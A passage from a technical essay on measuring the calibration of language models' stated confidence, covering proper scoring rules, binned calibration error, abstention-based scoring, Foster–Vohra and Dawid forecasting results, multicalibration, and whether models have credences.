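p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

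The second term does not depend on the report r. The first term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so r = p is the only best report.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward reporting the true probability. Suppose the score is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, without squaring, and lower scores are better. If an answer has a 0.8 probability of being correct, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Reporting 1 gives 0.2, so the rule favors exaggeration.

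On the usual reading, p is the forecaster's credence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this reading when they write that the expected Brier score is lowest when a model "reports its true belief". A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 who calculates the expected score of each possible report will find that 0.8 is best. This reading assumes that the forecaster has a credence. Explaining why the forecaster would report it also requires assuming that the forecaster is trying to get a good score.

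The other reading defines p without reference to belief, as the frequency of right answers among cases that are alike in the information available when the number is produced. For a sequence of outcomes, Foster and Hart state that the best forecasts are the true conditional probabilities given what has happened so far. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* likewise identifies the best stated confidence as the probability that the answer is right. For a finished set of answers, we can find the best number without using an expected value. If 40 of 50 answers were right and all of them must get the same number, 0.8 gives the lowest average squared error.

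The algebra is the same in both readings, but the recommendations differ if the forecaster's credence is wrong. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 in each of 50 answers, of which 40 are right. The person expects a score of 0.09 from reporting 0.9 and 0.10 from reporting 0.8 (lower is better), so honesty looks best. The actual scores are 0.17 for 0.9 and 0.16 for 0.8, so an insincere report of 0.8 would have scored better.

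One limitation, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge, is that the percentages may partly reflect how models follow instructions or respond to the prompt's framing, rather than the models' underlying uncertainty. This is a serious problem if the score is supposed to measure how well a model reports its credences. If the score measures how close the percentages are to the frequencies, their origin does not matter for the answers already scored, although it may matter for whether the result holds under a different prompt.

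In the second reading, the right confidence depends on the information available. Someone who knew only that 69 of the 100 answers were right should put 0.69 on each, while someone who could also see the three groups should use 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. *CALIBER* makes the same point about where the percentage appears in a model's reply. A percentage given before the reasoning and the answer can depend only on the question, but one given at the end can also depend on the reasoning and the answer. The two percentages could differ for the same question even if both were calibrated.

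### Problems with binned estimates

When a model uses many different confidence levels, there may be only a few answers at each. Researchers then usually sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The resulting expected calibration error depends partly on the choice of bins.

Ghosh and colleagues calculated calibration error with both 15 and 10 bins, using the same answers and confidence figures. With 15 bins, stated confidence had an error of 0.0366, clearly lower than the 0.0500 of a probe, a small program trained to estimate correctness from activity inside the model. With 10 bins, the two were nearly tied, at 0.0326 for stated confidence and 0.0338 for the probe.

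Rounded percentages make the calibration error more sensitive to the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell mostly on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Changing from 10 bins to 20 changed the expected calibration error by up to about 13% of its value. A bin that runs from 90 to 100 can hold nearly all the answers, and putting 90 in the bin below instead can move a large block of them. Michael and colleagues use a separate bin for answers stated with exactly 100% confidence. If a model uses very few values, the simplest solution is to group answers by exact value, as in the table above.

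Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. If 12 of the 20 answers at 0.5 were right, putting all 100 answers in one bin would lower the expected calibration error from 0.07 to 0.03.

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) describes the cancelling of overconfidence and underconfidence as a general limitation of expected calibration error. Finer bins don't help when the errors cancel among answers with the same stated confidence, which is another instance of the reference-class problem.

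Small samples push estimates of expected calibration error upwards, because the measure ignores the direction of each gap and so gaps that arise by chance add up. Suppose that, in the long run, exactly 80% of the answers a model gives with a stated confidence of 0.8 are correct. A bin of 10 such answers will still show a gap of about 10 percentage points on average, and a bin of 1,000 will show a gap of about one point.

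In the 100-answer example, a perfectly calibrated model with the same numbers of answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would have an average expected calibration error of about 0.054 through chance alone, so the observed 0.07 is weak evidence of miscalibration. If each answer at 0.5 had an even chance of being right, 8 or fewer of the 20 would be right about 25% of the time. If each answer at 0.9 had a 90% chance, 40 or fewer of the 50 would be right only about 2% of the time. The 0.9 is therefore probably too high, while the 0.5 may be fine.

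Smoothing the estimate can avoid the dependence on bins. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with SmoothECE. To estimate the gap near a confidence of 0.8, SmoothECE gives the most weight to answers close to 0.8 and gradually less to answers further away. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) combines SmoothECE with bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the graded answers with replacement and rescoring each sample. The spread of these scores shows how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. Like finer bins, smoothing can't reveal errors that cancel among answers with the same stated confidence.

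### Scoring by abstention

Evaluators can also test a model by letting it decline to answer instead of asking it for a number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, proposes adding the scoring rule to each question. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

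If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is greater than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which must be a misprint, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct figure.

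The same rule appears on other scales. Kalai and colleagues' later version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On every scale, answering is better than abstaining exactly when p exceeds t.

As with the Brier score, the derivation often refers to belief. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4 and derives a threshold of 0.8 for a system that "believes its answer is correct with probability p". But p can also be how often answers of that kind are right, and the threshold is still 0.8.

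In the 100-answer example, answering everything at t = 0.75 gives 69 − 31 × 3 = −24 points, which is worse than never answering. Giving only the 50 answers at 0.9 earns 40 − 10 × 3 = 10 points. The overstated confidence does no harm here because the stated 0.9 and the actual 0.8 are both above the threshold. At t = 0.85, the penalty for each wrong answer rises to about 5.7. A user who relied on the stated 0.9 would accept the same 50 answers and lose about 17 points, while abstaining would lose none. Miscalibration lowers the score when the threshold falls between the stated confidence and the actual frequency.

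The Brier score can be derived by adding up the results for every threshold. Suppose a user accepts an answer whenever its stated confidence r exceeds a threshold t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if right and −t if wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. Summed over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns r − r²/2 and a wrong one earns −r²/2. Each total equals half the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus half the squared error. For a fixed set of answers, the Brier score therefore ranks confidence figures by how well they would serve users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of such threshold scores.

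*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term "behavioral calibration" for answering when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise. Researchers can check it by comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers at different thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* observes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The model must also apply the threshold to its estimate.

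Moon tested these requirements separately, using twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The high abstention rate was therefore mostly due to the prompt's wording. Kalai and colleagues found that four much larger models abstained more as t rose, so Moon's result may not apply to models of that size.

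Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version of a model broke it on 40%. Moon describes such decisions as incompatible with beliefs that stay the same across thresholds. They are also incompatible with any procedure that assigns each question a fixed number and compares it with the threshold, so the check does not depend on whether the models have beliefs.

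In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. This suggests that they failed to apply the threshold even when they were given a good estimate. The result is not conclusive, because some models also seemed to rely on their own assessment of the answer.

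*Why RAGs Hallucinate* applied the penalty only when scoring replies and did not tell the tested systems about it. This measures how useful the systems would be to someone with a threshold of 0.8, but it can't show whether they would follow a threshold if given one.

### What a complete calibration claim states

A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the population of questions, the grading rule and the sample size, because changing any of these can change the result.

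In Moon's experiments, overconfidence in the token probabilities for multiple-choice answers rose by 9 points between two training stages of the same models, while accuracy hardly changed. At a fixed threshold of 0.75, average abstention rates ranged from 9% to 91% depending on how the instructions were worded. Moon also rescaled P(True) using one set of short factual questions, TriviaQA, and tested the rescaling on another, PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the rescaled figures led to a worse score than always abstaining, so a correction that fits one set of questions may do harm on another.

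Grading rules differ in accuracy. On 240 of Moon's replies, a language model grader agreed with checked labels 97% of the time, and a text-matching program 84%. The rule must also cover replies with no usable answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count these as a random choice with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would favor models that refuse hard questions. They ran 200 questions three times per model at temperature 1. The repeated runs show how much the replies vary, but the sample is still only 200 different questions.

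With these details, a claim about calibration needs no mental vocabulary. "The model is too sure of itself on trivia" could become:

Version 2 of the model answered a random sample of 100 questions from a named trivia set, once each, at temperature 1. The prompt asked for an answer followed by a percentage. Sixty-nine answers exactly matched the answer key, and stated confidence averaged 76%. Expected calibration error, with answers grouped by stated confidence, was 0.07. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.05 on a sample of this size.

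A published claim can combine a measurement with an explanation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included 50 questions that nobody could answer without special access, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They write that on these questions "models correctly recognise they are guessing but default to 25%". They measured how often the models stated 25% and how often they were right. The models often stated 25% and were right considerably more often than that. "Recognise" is an explanation of why they stated 25%. The paper's description of the prompt gives 25 as the figure for random guessing on a four-choice question. If the models saw that description, some of them may have taken the number from it, and the scores alone can't rule this out.

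## What a forecaster can achieve on a calibration test without knowledge

In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about what produces them. A good calibration record therefore doesn't by itself show that a forecaster knows something about the subject.

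### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the rules of probability. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster who makes a forecast every day, and learns how each one turned out before making the next, must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

When the forecaster announces 0.3, they think the event has a 30% chance given everything they know, including their own record. They therefore expect the difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average. From their point of view, the errors are like winnings from a series of fair bets, so the average error shrinks towards zero as the forecasts accumulate. The same holds for any long selection of days, such as those with a forecast near 0.3, provided the decision to include a day doesn't use that day's outcome.

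Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. After 100 days, the maximum has been above the named temperature 80 times. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster can learn from this record and name higher temperatures, but must again be certain that the maximum will exceed them half the time in the long run. In Dawid's words, a coherent forecaster has to "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however strong the evidence.

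Dawid found this result hard to accept, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. It conflicts with what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, the principle that nothing possible should get a probability of zero. It also rules out the obvious remedy of adjusting forecasts to match the past record. If it has rained on only 20% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster may want to say 20% next time. But the next 30% already takes that record into account, so the forecaster would have two probabilities for one event on the same information.

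Joseph Kadane was less worried in a comment printed with the paper. He argued that nobody could fully specify such a forecaster's probabilities, because that would mean anticipating every future discovery relevant to the weather and deciding in advance how to respond to it. He added that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. This is true, but it doesn't help someone deciding what to do after the 100 days above. Dawid thought that a record so improbable under the forecaster's own probabilities should cast doubt on them, even though revising them would be incoherent.

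He considered the dilemma harmless for "a constructed statistical system", such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a program tentatively and modify or discard it if it is miscalibrated. They never held its numbers as their own beliefs, so they can correct the numbers without being incoherent. A developer who relabels a language model's 90% as 70% is in the same position.

### Defeating any predictable forecaster

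Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent set of probabilities would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none would be, using an imaginary climate in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is 0.5 or lower, the chance of rain is x + 0.5. If x is higher, the chance is 1 − x. The chance of rain therefore never equals the forecast. For example, it rains on about 80% of the days given a forecast of 0.3 and on about 30% of the days given 0.7.

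A simpler version needs no chance at all. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace it to Hilary Putnam in 1963 and to Dawid's comment on Oakes's note. Each day goes as follows:

1. The forecaster announces a probability of rain.
2. If the number is below 0.5, it rains.
3. If the number is 0.5 or higher, it stays dry.

It rains on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on no other day, so every number the forecaster uses is off by at least 50 percentage points. Vovk and Shafer also point out that someone who bets at the forecaster's odds, on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and against it otherwise, can double their money every day without risking more than they have.

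A deterministic method can fail even though real weather doesn't respond to forecasts. If the method's forecasts depend only on the past record, anyone can run it in advance and choose each day's outcome to go against the forecast. This produces a fixed list of rainy and dry days on which the method is badly calibrated.

The argument depends on treating nearby forecasts as different. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.50, so that rainy and dry days alternate. Each forecast is off by about 50 percentage points when checked separately. Pooled, the forecasts average 0.495, which is close to the actual frequency of rain, 0.5. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) shows that deterministic methods can guarantee calibration if the test pools neighbouring forecasts smoothly.

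### How randomising guarantees calibration

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can succeed even if the test treats each forecast value separately. For any margin of error, some randomised method will very probably keep its calibration error below that margin in the long run, whatever the outcomes. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method and all past forecasts chooses the weather each day, provided the opponent can't see that day's random draw before choosing.

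According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". Hart also gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. Each day, the forecaster chooses one of N evenly spaced forecasts and the opponent chooses the weather. The forecaster wants a low calibration error after T days.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including any randomising. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed number. With N allowed forecasts and T days, rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N), and luck adds an expected error of at most ½√(N/T). Both bounds equal 1/(2N) when T = N³. With ten allowed forecasts and 1,000 days, the expected error is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

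So the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy the opponent might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games in which each player has finitely many options and may randomise. In such games, a player who can secure a certain result against each opposing strategy when that strategy is known also has a single strategy that secures the result against all of them. The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error at or below 0.1 without knowing anything about how the weather is chosen.

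Hart's proof shows that a method exists without providing one. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a very simple one. For each allowed forecast, the forecaster counts how often they have used it and how often it then rained. The forecast's error is the share of those days when it rained minus the forecast. If some forecast has an error of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the forecaster finds the lowest pair of neighbouring forecasts where there has been too much rain for the lower number and too little for the higher one, and picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

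For example, suppose the allowed forecasts are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The forecaster tries each once, in that order, and the weather is rain, rain, dry, rain, dry. The errors are then +1, +0.75, −0.5, +0.25 and −1. The next five days might go like this (the weather and the draws are invented):

| Day | Options | Forecast drawn | Weather | New record of that forecast | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
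| 6 | 0.25 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.5 | Rain | 1 rainy day in 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Dry | 1 in 3 | −0.17 |
| 8 | 0.25 (18%) or 0.5 (82%) | 0.5 | Rain | 2 in 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rain | 3 in 5 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 0.75 (80%) or 1 (20%) | 0.75 | Dry | 1 in 2 | −0.25 |

On day 6, rain would improve the record of 0.5 and worsen the record of 0.25, and a dry day would do the reverse. The opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which number the forecaster will draw. The probabilities of the draw balance the two errors, so neither choice worsens calibration much on average. The average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by use, falls from 0.70 after day 5 to 0.375 after day 10. In the long run, its expected value will be at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts. That limit is 0.125 here and would be 0.05 for forecasts in steps of 0.1.

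The method uses only five pairs of counts and no meteorology, so it would work equally well on a list of unrelated events, such as elections and football matches. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting", because it chooses each forecast to repair the past record and does not predict anything. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, points out that in a similar method the randomising "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

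### Judging expertise by the Brier score

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Anyone can make the calibration part of the score small with a method like the one above. The refinement part depends on how well the forecaster sorts the days. If rain is as random as a fair coin, no method can be expected to score below 0.25 in the long run. But suppose the first day of a rainy spell is followed by a second rainy day 90% of the time. A forecaster who has noticed this can give a separate forecast for days that follow a first rainy day, and the refinement score on those days is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

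Foster and Hart also show how to correct a forecaster's calibration without losing this expertise. They replace each forecast with the share of rainy days among the earlier days with the same forecast. If the forecaster says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one, as in the earlier example, the corrected forecasts are 100% and 0% from the third day onwards. Whoever makes the corrections needs no knowledge of the weather, because the forecaster has already separated the rainy days from the dry ones. In general, the corrected forecasts' long-run score will be at least as good as the original forecaster's refinement score, whatever the weather.

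Comparisons of expertise can depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a method that guarantees calibration under the Brier score also does so under every other bounded proper scoring rule. Refinement doesn't carry over in the same way. In their example, one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another proper rule. Different decisions correspond to different proper rules, so which forecaster is better may depend on the decision the user faces.

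A Brier score alone also can't show that a forecaster has knowledge. *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) presents a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test almost always passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, then someone who knows only the test can pass it just as reliably. For example, suppose a test sets a maximum Brier score for forecasts of fair coin flips. Someone who knows the true probabilities scores 0.25, so a stricter limit would fail them. But a limit of 0.25 would also pass anyone who always says 50%, whatever the events. The score is therefore more informative for comparing forecasters on the same events than for testing one forecaster alone.

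Calibration is still useful to people who rely on forecasts. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives the example of a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and wants to take an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 70%. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can apply this rule without studying the forecaster's record.

### Models that answer a fixed set of questions

The forecaster in Foster and Vohra's theorem learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In most tests of language models, the model answers a fixed set of questions without being told which answers were right, so the theorem doesn't apply. No method can guarantee good calibration without this feedback. If a model's stated confidence averages m, its calibration error is 1 − m when all its answers are right and m when all are wrong. At least one of these errors is 0.5 or more, even if the model randomises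 its stated confidence.

Good calibration on new questions is harder to get than good calibration with feedback, but it may show little about which answers are right. Suppose developers know from earlier tests that a model gets about 70% of similar questions right, and they adjust it to state 70% every time. If the new questions are random draws from the same population, the model will be calibrated, but its stated confidence won't separate right answers from wrong ones because it never varies. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) contrasts this kind of held-out test with use after release, when the data may change unpredictably.

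The theorem applies in full when feedback is available. Suppose a company's software grades each of a model's answers before the next question arrives. A separate program could use Foster and Hart's counting method to give each answer a percentage chance of being right. The percentages would become calibrated even though the program never reads the questions or the answers. The program's table of counts has no knowledge of the subject and no conviction, so a calibration record alone is not evidence that a language model has either.

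Dawid's theorem depends on feedback too. Someone who takes a quiz without learning the results can coherently doubt their own calibration. Suppose they give each answer a 90% chance of being right because they think their long-run accuracy is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. Each 90% is coherent, but they are sure that their long-run accuracy will not be 90%. They can't treat their answers as independent, because finding one mistake would raise the probability of the 85% rate from 50% to 75%. So even if a language model had coherent credences and reported them, those credences would not have to imply that it is calibrated on a fixed set of questions.

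### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Stricter tests can still use only questions, stated confidence and outcomes. Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper gives an example in which two dry days and two rainy days keep alternating, and the forecast is always a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated over all days, over odd days and over even days. But they fail a test on the days that follow two dry days, because it rains on all of them.

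Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends this idea to many groups at once. The tester chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires stated confidence to be calibrated within each. For every group g and every level c,

P(right | stated confidence = c and the question is in g) ≈ c.

In the earlier railway example, a model gave a confidence of 80% for 1,000 answers, and 800 were right. It got 60% of the 200 dates right, and 90% of the 50 dates that were railway openings. To be calibrated on dates and on railway openings as well as overall, it could give 90% for the railway openings, 50% for the other 150 dates and 85% for the remaining 800 answers. This would lower its Brier score from 0.160 to 0.144. Multicalibration can therefore require some discrimination, which ordinary calibration does not. The choice of reference class also matters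 less, because the stated confidence has to match the accuracy in many classes, but multicalibration does not ensure this in classes that the tester left out.

The number of graded answers limits the number of groups. Dividing the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA evenly among 20 subjects and ten levels of confidence would leave about 22 answers in each group. At an accuracy of 80%, luck alone would produce an average gap of about seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

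Dwork and colleagues introduced outcome indistinguishability in 2021 as a test of whether actual outcomes can be distinguished from outcomes simulated using the stated probabilities. To apply it to a language model, one simulates outcomes by marking each answer right with the model's stated probability. A tester, which is an algorithm from some chosen family, then receives either the actual outcomes or the simulated ones. The model passes if no tester in the family can identify which it received much better than by guessing. When testers also receive the stated probabilities, this requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.

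Whether the model passes depends on what the tester can check. If the model states 80% for all 200 dates, a tester can tell the lists apart by counting the right answers, because the actual list has 120 and the simulated one has about 160. With the revised percentages, both lists have about 120, so counting no longer works. A tester with a good history book could still tell them apart, because only the actual list would consistently agree with the book. To pass against that tester, the model would have to state 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones.

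With feedback, a forecaster who starts with no knowledge can also pass these stricter tests. Vovk and Shafer prove that randomised forecasts can pass any given battery of statistical tests. But passing a demanding battery requires informative forecasts. In the example with two dry and two rainy days, a method that starts with no knowledge of the weather must end up giving rain a probability close to 100% on days after two dry days to pass the check on those days.

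If a language model that gets no feedback passed a multicalibration test on new questions, that would show that its stated confidence reflects the differences in accuracy between the groups tested. A reader who knew only the stated confidence and which of those groups a question belonged to would have no reason to adjust that confidence. Passing would not show that the model was convinced of anything, because a program that looked up the model's past accuracy for each combination of groups could also pass.

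## Whether language models have degrees of belief to report

A language model is far more complicated than a table of past accuracy, and researchers often write as if its percentages express credences. Keeling and Street argue that these researchers generally mean this literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but think current evidence doesn't settle the question. They also argue that even if models do have credences, the usual methods for measuring them may fail to track them, in which case published statements about how confident a model is would generally be false.

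### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

A sentence like "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" seems to describe the model, and researchers support such sentences with measurements, as they would any factual claim. Keeling and Street give this as a first reason to read the sentences literally, and then reject two other readings.

Researchers describe language models as confident in claims about films and medicine, as well as in claims about which word comes next. These descriptions therefore can't all be shorthand for token probabilities.

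On the other reading, the 75% is an elicited probability, with no claim that it measures a credence. This reading has much in its favor. It is enough for a user who has to decide how much weight to give an answer, and it fits how some researchers use mental words. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue for a statistics blog, has a speaker on medical decisions by language models mention the models' "beliefs". The audience objects to that word and then to each replacement, including "subjective distributions" and "risk representations". In the comments, Jessica explains that "belief distribution" is the conventional name for the probabilities elicited from an agent in a decision problem. A commenter replied that the word "belief" still encourages people to think of a model as a person, which is a good reason for authors to say which sense they intend.

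A reported probability that isn't a credence still has to be the probability of something. *What's this probability you're reporting?* raises this problem for people who give a probability "according to my model" and add that it isn't their overall credence. Unless they explain how they got the number, listeners can't tell what it refers to or what to do with it. A language model's "80%" can easily be explained as the share of correct answers among those the model labels 80% when given this prompt and this kind of question.

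Keeling and Street reject the elicited reading because researchers say their aim is honesty. They take two senses of honesty from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. A model is objectively honest if it gives accurate information, and subjectively honest if it is honest about itself and its internal state. Calibrated numbers could serve the first aim without serving the second. Lin and colleagues made this point in 2022, warning that a model could become calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". According to Keeling and Street, researchers who worry about imitation must think that the model has confidence of its own, which the imitation would fail to report.

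This is good evidence about what those researchers want to measure, but little evidence about models. Eighteenth-century chemists meant it literally when they said that burning wood released phlogiston, which does not exist. The argument may not even show that the researchers are committed to models having credences. A researcher can look for a model's own confidence while suspecting that there is only imitation, just as a doctor can test for a disease without assuming that the patient has it. If imitation can produce calibration, a good calibration result supports only a claim about elicited probabilities, whatever the researcher hoped to measure.

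Copying how a calibrated person expresses confidence does not make a model calibrated. Suppose a model imitates a geographer who is right nine times in ten when she says "90%". If only 60% of the model's own answers are right when it says "90%", it is badly calibrated. The model would have to copy the geographer's answers too, which works only for questions she has answered somewhere in the training text. To be calibrated on new questions and also separate right answers from wrong ones, the model needs some internal state, not necessarily a credence, that varies with its chance of being right.

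### Credence as a role inside the model

Keeling and Street interpret the claim that models have credences to mean that models have the same kind of mental state that people have, running on different hardware. The simplest way to make sense of this is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. A high credence in rain, for example, is a state that dark clouds tend to cause and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. A computation could satisfy this definition because it doesn't require neurons. It doesn't require feelings either, so one can be a functionalist about credence and still deny that any model is conscious.

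For a functionalist, a degree of belief is an internal state that both responds to evidence and affects choices. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which treats belief as a quantitative, functional variable, reports that models showed high confidence when the prompt contained evidence that fitted the question and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. A credence should respond to evidence this way, but this result does not show that models have an internal state that does so and also affects their choices.

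One could try to infer degrees of belief from what models can do. Some can move around a simulated space using text commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Internal degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but Keeling and Street think that statistical patterns in language might explain it too. They also discuss probes that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activity carries information about truth, but this doesn't establish that the model has beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to correlate with what is true, a probe could succeed by detecting those desires.

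*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by what makes them correct. If it rains, a belief that the sun will shine is mistaken, but a hope for sunshine is not. A state could pass this test and still be all-or-nothing, with no degree to report as a percentage.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as the locations of major cities. It should be coherent, giving the same result for paraphrases and roughly obeying the rules of probability. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for both cities and arithmetic. And the model should use it to produce its output.

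Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate "use", one of their four requirements, with a prompt that describes a rainy day and offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. Suppose the model picks the umbrella, but picks the newspaper after researchers alter its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the statement registers as false. That would be evidence that the model was relying on the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree and accept that models may have nothing that meets them.

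They considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate. They grant that this may be more appealing philosophically, since a model trained on misleading text could draw sensible but false conclusions. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test and because true beliefs explain success better. Their first requirement, like a calibration test, therefore measures agreement with the facts and leaves open how good the model's grounds are. They add that trusting a model does not always require looking inside it, and that reliable estimates of uncertainty may be enough in some settings.

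### From outputs to credences

Keeling and Street's third claim concerns stated confidence, sampling agreement and token probabilities as ways of finding out a model's credence.

They object to stated confidence because chance affects it. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Because sampling is random, the model may output 95% in one reply and 93% in the next, so no single reply can be read as the credence. They accept that many replies might do better. If 95% is the most common figure in 100 trials and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 0.95 is a plausible inference. People's reports probably vary in a similar way. Chance is therefore a reason to average many replies. A more serious possibility is that the replies cluster tightly around a number unrelated to any credence.

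Sampling agreement depends on settings that the user chooses. In the earlier example, a model answers Fincher 40% of the time. If each name is one token, lowering the temperature increases the share of the most common answer. Top-p sampling also increases it, because the model then samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a limit p.

| Setting | Fincher | Coppola | Tarantino |
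|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens kept | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5, all tokens kept | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| Temperature 0.1, all tokens kept | 78.6% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.5 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0% |

If the model has a credence about Fincher, it presumably comes from the trained network and doesn't change when a user adjusts a setting. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1 and keeping all tokens, because developers typically train models at that temperature. This choice is less natural for chat models. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe, developers train these models again on people's ratings of replies, so the probabilities also reflect which replies people liked.

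Keeling and Street find no explanation of why the spread of a model's answers should match a credence, even with the right settings. In people, the two often differ. Someone who is 60% sure that Fincher directed the film will say Fincher every time if asked ten times for a best guess.

Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Getting from one to the other takes a rule, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They test three. Suppose the prompt is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model assigns these probabilities to the first word of its reply (the figures are invented):

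| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Other affirmative words, such as "Absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.05 |
| "Probably" or "Perhaps" | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant words, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.60. This ignores "Absolutely", which affirms the claim just as well.

The additive principle counts all the affirmative words and gives a credence of 0.75. The same rule gives a credence of 0.05 in the denial, so the two sum to 0.80 when they should sum to 1.

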